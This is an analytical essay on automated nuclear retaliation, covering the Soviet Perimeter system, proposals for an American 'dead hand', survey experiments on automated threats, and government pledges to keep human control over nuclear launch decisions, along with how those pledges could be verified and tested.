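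In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has a doomsday machine. According to Slate, even one accidental or unauthorised American bomb could set it off. The machine deters nobody because the Soviet leaders have not yet told anyone that it exists.

Schelling wanted a threat that a sane government could make and an enemy could believe. His answer, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government may be unable to convince anyone that it would choose nuclear war. It can still take a step, such as putting its forces on alert, that might lead to war through an accident or a loss of control. The other side then has to decide whether to run that risk. Suppose giving way would cost it *L*, a nuclear war would cost it *W*, and *p* is the chance that standing firm leads to war. It does better to give way if

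p × W > L

If war is 1,000 times as bad as giving way, any risk above 0.1% should be enough.

Strategists compare such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. The trick fails if the other driver doesn't see it, or has just done the same thing.

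Public threats, forces on high alert and predelegation all reduce a leader's control over whether to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Delegating Destruction* that somebody still has to decide to launch in each case. An automatic system would come closer to removing human control entirely, although leaders would have to build it, switch it on and leave it on.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system, officially named Perimeter and often called Dead Hand, that superficially resembles Kahn's machine. It became widely known in 1993, when Blair wrote about it in the New York Times. The Independent reported his claim that President Yeltsin had inherited a "Doomsday machine" and noted that other specialists thought this was unlikely but possible.

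Perimeter itself was a way of sending orders. Its rockets carried radio transmitters that could pass a launch command directly to missile silos if an attack had destroyed the usual links. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains how it fitted into the wider command system:

1. In peacetime, the forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order.
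2. If leaders suspected an attack, they could send a "preliminary command". This opened the channels for a launch order and gave at least one reserve command post conditional authority to issue it.
3. The General Staff then waited for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the leaders were alive, they could still choose not to retaliate.
4. The reserve post could order a launch only if it had confirmed nuclear explosions and had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

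Podvig thinks leaders might have sent the preliminary command fairly readily because it did not launch anything. But the designers of the command system aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

David Hoffman, who wrote a book about the system, said in an interview published by Daily Kos (2009) that three or four duty officers at the reserve post sat in a concrete globe deep underground with a checklist. They had to establish whether the leadership had switched the system on, whether all communication with the Kremlin and the commanders had stopped, and whether seismic and other sensors indicated nuclear strikes. If all three were true, they had the authority to launch. Outsiders don't know how much freedom the officers would have had to refuse.

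### Was it ever fully automatic?

The Soviet military considered removing the officers. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told the American researcher John Hines in 1993 that his team had designed a trigger for the command rockets. The trigger would have launched them by itself if light, radiation and seismic sensors detected an attack and the leaders were dead or out of contact. Surikov's director and a senior Communist Party official approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) quotes Surikov as saying that the trigger "was never realized".

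Nine months earlier, Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general of the missile forces, had told Hines the opposite. He described a working system that needed nobody to push a button, though it would be switched on only in a crisis (Hines and Mishulovich, 1992, *Interview with Colonel General Korobushin*). Yet Surikov named Korobushin as the adviser who had persuaded Akhromeev to reject the trigger. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that other witnesses also disagreed. General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviet military had stopped work on automatic systems because they were too dangerous and unreliable, while several others said that the trigger was in place.

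A document from the time is better evidence than these memories. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who ran the party's military-industry department, complained that his colleagues were neglecting a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". Leaders would activate it in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) published the passage. Belyakov would have had little reason to complain if such a system already existed. Podvig concludes from the Soviet documents that the idea lacked support among the leaders and the command system never operated this way.

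The Soviet government kept even the partly human version secret. Valery Yarynich, who had visited its bunkers, later called this "utter stupidity", because a retaliatory system deters only an enemy who knows about it, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). But Yarynich also told Wired magazine, as quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, that the designers wanted to restrain their own side. In this account, a leader who knew that retaliation would follow even after his death could wait out an uncertain warning instead of launching at once. This benefit did not depend on the Americans knowing about the system.

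Perimeter probably still exists. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* quoted the journalist Nicholas Thompson in 2009 as saying it was in place but on lower alert. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) cites an interview in which Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, described it as improved and working. Neither statement shows that Russia has made it automatic. Podvig thinks the basic procedures are probably the same as in Soviet times, although Russia's published 2020 doctrine and its 2024 revision now explicitly allow a launch based on warning data alone.

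### The proposal for an American system

Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, want the United States to consider a dead hand of its own. Their argument has four premises:

1. New Russian and Chinese weapons leave less time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile, for example, might hit its target six minutes after launch.
2. A president may be unable to make a decision and send an order in that time.
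3. An enemy that expects to prevent retaliation has less reason to hold back from attacking.
4. Software could detect the attack, match it to a response the president had already approved, and order that response in time.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes a system with manual and automatic modes. Soon after an election, the new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the chosen response that best matched the attack under way. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response without asking. The president would switch to automatic in a crisis and tell the enemy, as Belyakov had proposed in 1985. A president could therefore decide in one peacetime meeting how the whole arsenal would be used years later.

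The claim that warning times are shrinking is only partly right. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) points out that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more warning, even if they cannot tell where it will land. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, threatens ports and coastal cities but could not reach Strategic Command's inland headquarters. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive with little warning, but Soviet submarines posed the same danger during the Cold War. The problem is therefore an old one, though it may still be serious.

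A more serious weakness is the assumption that retaliation has to be fast. Michael Horowitz, quoted in *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), replies that a country able to retaliate later can cope with less warning time, and American submarines already provide that ability. O'Brien suggests giving submarine captains letters of last resort, as Britain does, and restoring the ability to refuel the president's aircraft in flight. The surviving force need not be large. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which only about 15% of mobile missile launchers were assumed to survive an attack, but those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

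Lowther and McGiffin listed strengthening the forces that would survive a first strike as an alternative to automation, but objected that it would mean accepting many American deaths in that strike. Automatic retaliation, however, could prevent those deaths only by deterring the attack, as stronger surviving forces would. The extra speed of automation would matter mainly for the land-based missiles.

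It is also doubtful that software could judge an attack correctly. Horowitz notes that, without any real attacks to learn from, designers would have to train it on simulated data. Lowther and McGiffin reply that warning systems collect plenty of real data for narrower tasks, such as recognising the heat of a missile launch. Both are right. Countries test missiles often enough to provide data on launches, but judging whether a launch is part of an attack is harder than detecting it. O'Brien adds that an enemy would feed the sensors false data before a conflict and attack them during it, so the software could not rely on its data the way software that plays the board game Go can.

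Lowther and McGiffin would guard against mistakes by requiring several differently designed algorithms to agree, and calling in a person if they did not. A convincing decoy might still fool all of them if they used the same sensor data. The rule would also recreate the always/never dilemma in software, because an attacker could stop the automatic response by deceiving a single algorithm. The decision would then go back to the president, who by Lowther and McGiffin's own argument would not have enough time.

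Manual mode keeps the human gate, but the gate may be weak. Field describes a study in which pilots said they would not believe an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they believed it anyway, then told the researchers there had been other evidence when there was none. A president under far greater pressure might do the same when a screen showed an attack and a response that he or she had already approved.

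### Do automated threats make people back down?

Lowther and McGiffin want automation to deter an attack on their own country. Schwartz and Horowitz tested a more aggressive use, in which an invader threatens anyone who helps the victim. Participants read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and that President Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European member if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

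The table gives the effect of the automated threat compared with the human-controlled one.

| | Study 1, September 2023 | Study 2, February 2024 | Study 3, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 UK adults | About 1,060 UK adults | 117 members of the UK Parliament (MPs) |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% in both) |
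| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | No significant difference | About nine points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use if NATO did not cross it | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In Study 1, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not, but between 42% and 47% in each group supported it. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to make people feel more threatened by Russia, more willing to pay for defence and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. None of these effects was significant, perhaps because any nuclear threat already made those views nearly as strong as they could be.

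The automated version in Study 1 stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Study 2 left this out, along with the matching sentence about Putin. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs reversed this pattern. They were less willing to cross the line under an automated threat, though they did not think Russia was any more likely to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or thought voters would forgive them more readily for backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence from the three studies "somewhat inconsistent". They theorize that automation makes a threat more believable and so makes people back down, but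 only Study 1 found both effects. The result for MPs amounts to about ten people changing sides, and each MP saw both versions, which may have drawn attention to the difference.

The accident figures also complicate the theory. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might help the side making the threat. But giving way protects a country only from the risk that standing firm adds. If *a* is the chance of an accidental launch even when the country gives way, Schelling's condition becomes

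(p − a) × W > L

In Study 1, automation raised *p* by 12.3 points and *a* by slightly more, so the gap between them hardly changed. By this measure, people had no additional reason to give way. Those who opposed crossing the line may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once the crisis ended, or the idea of a computer with nuclear weapons may simply have frightened them.

A real government would also have to convince its enemy that the machine was on. The experiments avoided this problem by having intelligence agencies confirm it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) expect this to be difficult because no state would share the program's code, in which an enemy might find a weakness, and because a state could bluff to get the benefits without the danger. They think even an unproven claim might work if it seemed possible. They still advise NATO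 countries against building such a system, and recommend forces that can survive a first strike as the best protection against another country's system.

### What a false alarm would do

An automatic system frightens an enemy because nobody can stop it once its conditions are met. That also means there would be nobody like Petrov to question a false alarm. An override would reduce this danger, but an enemy might then count on the leaders to use it.

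Automation could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough deliberate attacks. It lowers the total risk of nuclear war only if

fall in the yearly chance of a deliberate attack > yearly chance of a false launch that a person would have stopped

The left side cannot exceed the chance of an attack without the machine. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year and there is one serious false alarm a year, roughly the American rate around 1980. Even if the machine deterred every attack, it would have to act wrongly on fewer than one in 1,000 of the alarms that people would have stopped. If it deterred half the attacks, the limit would be one in 2,000.

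The trigger determines how often a machine faces a false alarm. None of the well-known false warnings of the Cold War involved a nuclear explosion, so none would have met Perimeter's conditions, even if no officers had been involved. The American system proposed in 2019 would respond to incoming weapons before they exploded, so it would have had to identify each of those warnings as false. The imaginary Russian system in the experiments would respond to NATO strike aircraft, which also fly in exercises. A machine that waits for nuclear explosions is therefore much less likely to fire by mistake, but it cannot help a country seize territory, such as Estonia, by deterring conventional air strikes.

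Perimeter could still start a nuclear war by accident, despite its conditions for launch. RAND treats a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three routes to inadvertent nuclear war. If leaders had sent the preliminary command during a crisis, one accidental nuclear explosion and a breakdown in communications might have looked like the start of a war to the officers at the reserve post. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have assumed a single explosion was an accident and chosen not to respond. The officers would have had much less information for that judgement, and an automatic trigger would not have made it.

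If two rival countries both installed automatic retaliation systems, a mistaken launch by one would trigger the other's system. The launch would be a real attack, so the second system would be working as designed when it retaliated.

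## Government promises of human control and how they could be tested

Rival governments could avoid that danger by promising not to let machines start a nuclear war. According to the Arms Control Association, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made or endorsed some promise of human control. It lists no statement from Israel or North Korea. The promises differ in what people must control, so a system that breaks one may be allowed under another.

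| Who made the statement | Wording |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | People control and take part in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
| Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" |
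| China, November 2025 | People "take the ultimate responsibility", and relevant weapons stay "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement and involvement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
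| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use |

The 2022 paper, which the three governments submitted to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), makes the broadest promise, covering both what leaders learn before they decide and what crews do afterwards. The American statement of May 2026 is similar but drops the words "all actions critical to". Under that wording, a government could claim to have a human in the loop for "informing" a decision if one officer checked one stage of the warning, even if software did everything else.

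AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites Section 1638 among laws and agreements that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions, but the section is weaker than a prohibition. In it, Congress declared a policy that AI "should not" compromise a principle, and that principle applies only to carrying out a decision the president has already made.

Russia was the last of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to make a statement on human control of nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) listed China, France, Britain and the United States as having made such commitments, but not Russia. Russia's report to the 2026 NPT conference, as translated in Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), calls decisive human involvement "an absolute constant" and notes that the president takes the decision to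 use nuclear weapons. The newsletter's author knew of no earlier Russian statement like it. The passage mentions "technological progress" but does not name AI, and people could play a "decisive" part while machines performed most of the tasks.

Governments that promise human control have not necessarily supported a common rule. Mexico sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject in autumn 2025, and it passed although all five recognised nuclear powers opposed it.

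### Three hard cases

Suppose an AI program examines satellite data, labels each signal "attack" or "no attack", and passes the label to officers. The Biden–Xi statement, section 1638 and India's statement all allow this, because a person still decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 paper is stricter because it also requires human control of actions critical to informing that decision. Labelling a signal is surely one of these actions if the label could lead officers to alert the president. An officer who sees the sensor data and can overrule the program would probably be enough to meet the requirement.

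It is less certain that "in the loop" covers the assessment of early warnings. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that in nuclear command the phrase has historically meant that people check the system's information as well as make the launch decision. But *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* finds it unclear whether the loop includes assessing early warning. It describes a hypothetical chain with no people in it, running from the sensors to a confident recommendation for the national leader. The leader would technically be a human in the loop but would have no other information. This arrangement would break the 2022 promise if governments took the word "informing" seriously.

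An AI program that drafts the president's list of options raises the same question, but banning it could do harm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), a former American arms control official, thinks AI might supplement the ready-made strike plans by quickly producing one that spares certain targets, and might estimate the civilian harm from each option. The 2022 paper allows such uses if people control the drafting. However, the program is useful because it works faster than planners, and that speed leaves them little time to check its work. The officer who approves the list might then meet few of the conditions for an effective gate.

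The promises differ on a system that detects an attack and will launch in five minutes unless a person says no. Section 1638 excludes it most clearly, because silence is not a positive human action. Under the Biden–Xi wording, a government could argue that a leader who can stop the launch controls the decision. China's 2025 wording is looser still, because leaders who had switched the system on would have authorised its actions. Russia's report seems to exclude such a system, because it leaves the decision to the president.

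None of these governments has said how long before a launch the human decision may come, or how much it may cover. Lowther and McGiffin's proposed automatic system would carry out a response that the president had chosen in peacetime, perhaps years earlier. Its supporters could say that a person had made the decision, which is all the Biden–Xi statement requires. Section 1638 would still be an obstacle, because nobody would have to act at the time of launch. Winnefeld's plan for a delayed strike fits the promises better, since the president would order the strike after the warning and crews would carry it out.

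### The looser rule for conventional weapons

For weapons in general, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American forces may therefore use an air-defence system that fires unless an operator stops it, an arrangement that section 1638 discourages for nuclear weapons. The different treatment makes sense because an interceptor must fire within seconds and does far less damage than a nuclear weapon if it fires wrongly. The White House memorandum that ordered an update of the directive in June 2026 sets only an on-the-loop standard, which is also looser than the nuclear promises.

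*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* prefers to describe human control with words such as "appropriate" or "meaningful", even for nuclear weapons, because they draw attention to what the person contributes. But the government using the weapon usually decides what is appropriate.

Russia rejects "meaningful human control" as a term for international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. In a paper on military AI in general, the Russian Federation (2026) argues that each state should choose its own forms of control and that these need not be direct. They could include limits on a weapon's targets, area and operating time, or the ability to switch it off. Such limits narrow the scope of an authorisation and can make a weapon safer. But if Russia applied the same definition to its nuclear forces, a system that fired unless someone stopped it could count as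 under human control.

### Would any leader do what the promises forbid?

Critics say the promises require governments to give up nothing, because they forbid only what no leader would do. Ford calls the subject of the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit", since the decision to launch nuclear weapons is probably the last one a leader would hand to a computer. AI Frontiers adds that an elected leader who proposed doing so would soon lose power, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to let anyone or anything else decide. Ford worries more about conventional war, where software that picks the most useful military targets might choose command posts that also control nuclear weapons.

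Schwartz and Horowitz agree that most leaders are unlikely to automate a launch, but they describe circumstances in which one might. A leader might fear that a first strike would kill the whole government, or that an enemy using AI would win a conventional war within days. A leader already losing such a war might want a more believable nuclear threat. Authoritarian rule could also make automation more likely, because a dictator who distrusts his generals might trust a machine more.

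Ford allows for exceptions. One is Perimeter, which he describes as automatic, although the better evidence is that officers would have made the final decision. Another is a full-scale nuclear war that has already begun, when a government might let AI find and attack the enemy's remaining weapons because speed would matter more than judgement. He accepts that this would hardly be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement.

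The critics are right that most of the promises leave out the likelier danger, AI that shapes what leaders believe. But banning something unlikely is still worthwhile if it could prevent a nuclear war. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call the 2024 statement a valuable first step. They also report that AI in nuclear operations is a low priority at the Pentagon for now, so governments may still have time to agree on details. A leader would have the most reason to break the promises when losing a war.

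### Why verification is hard

In past arms control, satellites could count missile silos and submarines and observe missile tests, but they cannot observe software. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that even intrusive inspections would achieve little. Inspectors would have to read the code actually running on a computer, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose or install different code after they left. Changing "launch if a person approves" to "launch unless a person objects" might take minutes, compared with the years needed to build a silo.

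Secrecy also makes these promises harder to test. States hide how their command systems work because an enemy who understood one could look for ways to disable it. Inspectors might be able to confirm that two officers must turn keys in a launch centre, but they would have to examine the whole network to confirm that no other route to a launch existed, and no nuclear state is likely to allow that.

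A country that automates its forces to frighten an enemy has to announce it, so it would break its promise of human control in public. A secret system for retaliation would be much harder to detect, and so would a gradual increase in what officers leave to software.

Schwartz and Horowitz want a legally binding agreement even though compliance may be impossible to verify, because breaking a formal promise has more serious consequences. Governments could also announce that they would impose sanctions if their intelligence agencies found an automated launch system. Schwartz and Horowitz also want each country to write the promise into its own law. This might work where inspections cannot, because an engineer or officer ordered to remove a human gate would have legal grounds to refuse.

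### Testing the systems

A government can also test its own systems without showing them to anyone else. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) recommends that every nuclear-armed country hold fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of anything that could lead to the accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but both assumptions may be false for AI. Reviewers would also have to look beyond nuclear command, because AI used in intelligence or cyber operations can affect how leaders interpret a warning. APLN's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), a joint statement with groups including China's Grandview Institution,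 also supports fail-safe measures.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which followed a meeting of more than 60 specialists, suggests that such testing should measure how well people and AI perform together and how the software copes with deliberate deception. It also warns of function creep, in which a program approved for something safe, such as maintenance, is gradually used for more sensitive work. A review every few years could miss this, so the proposal for continuous incident reporting would help. Reviews also help only if someone acts on them. In the 1970s, for example, the Pentagon took years to accept Sandia's warnings about its older nuclear weapons.

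Saltini and Pan suggest limiting the chance of an accidental nuclear launch to one in 10 million a year, which would give reviewers a number to test against. This limit is ten times stricter than the benchmark the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set for reactors by 1986, which was less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation.

An invented example shows how demanding that is. Suppose an AI system produces false attack data once a year. Automatic checks miss the error one time in 100, operators miss it one time in 100, and a leader who receives the warning launches one time in ten. If these failures are independent, the yearly risk is

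1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001

This is one in 100,000, or 100 times the limit. If the operators rely on the same data as the automatic checks and miss half the errors that the checks miss, the risk rises to one in 2,000, or 5,000 times the limit.

Saltini and Pan also propose a broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war. This may be easier to test, because reviewers could compare a command system with and without the AI while keeping their other assumptions the same. They acknowledge that such calculations account poorly for human and organisational failings, which is one reason reactor regulators still require several layers of protection. Those regulators can also order an unsafe reactor to close, a power nobody has over a nuclear arsenal.

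Kimball (2026), of the Arms Control Association, proposes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that governments discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak might, for example, stop conventional targeting software from selecting a radar that also gives warning of nuclear attack. This would address Ford's main worry, but an enemy who knew which sites the software avoided could place ordinary weapons beside them. Kimball also wants regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and less reliance on prompt retaliation. Relying less on prompt retaliation would give people more time to question a warning, whatever software had produced it.

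Missile-launch notification is much easier to verify than any limit on software. Satellites can detect a missile test, and the other country knows whether it received notice. Notification also removes a cause of false alarms. Norway's letter might have prevented one in 1995 if it had reached the Russian radar crew. India and Pakistan have an agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, but it would not have helped with the BrahMos launch in 2022, because the BrahMos is a cruise missile and the launch was accidental.

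The United States has proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers notify one another of launches, but they had not agreed to this by May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Congressional Research Service also found it unclear whether the United States or China had done anything to follow up the Biden–Xi statement. China reportedly gave the United States little notice before testing a submarine-launched missile on 6 July. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.
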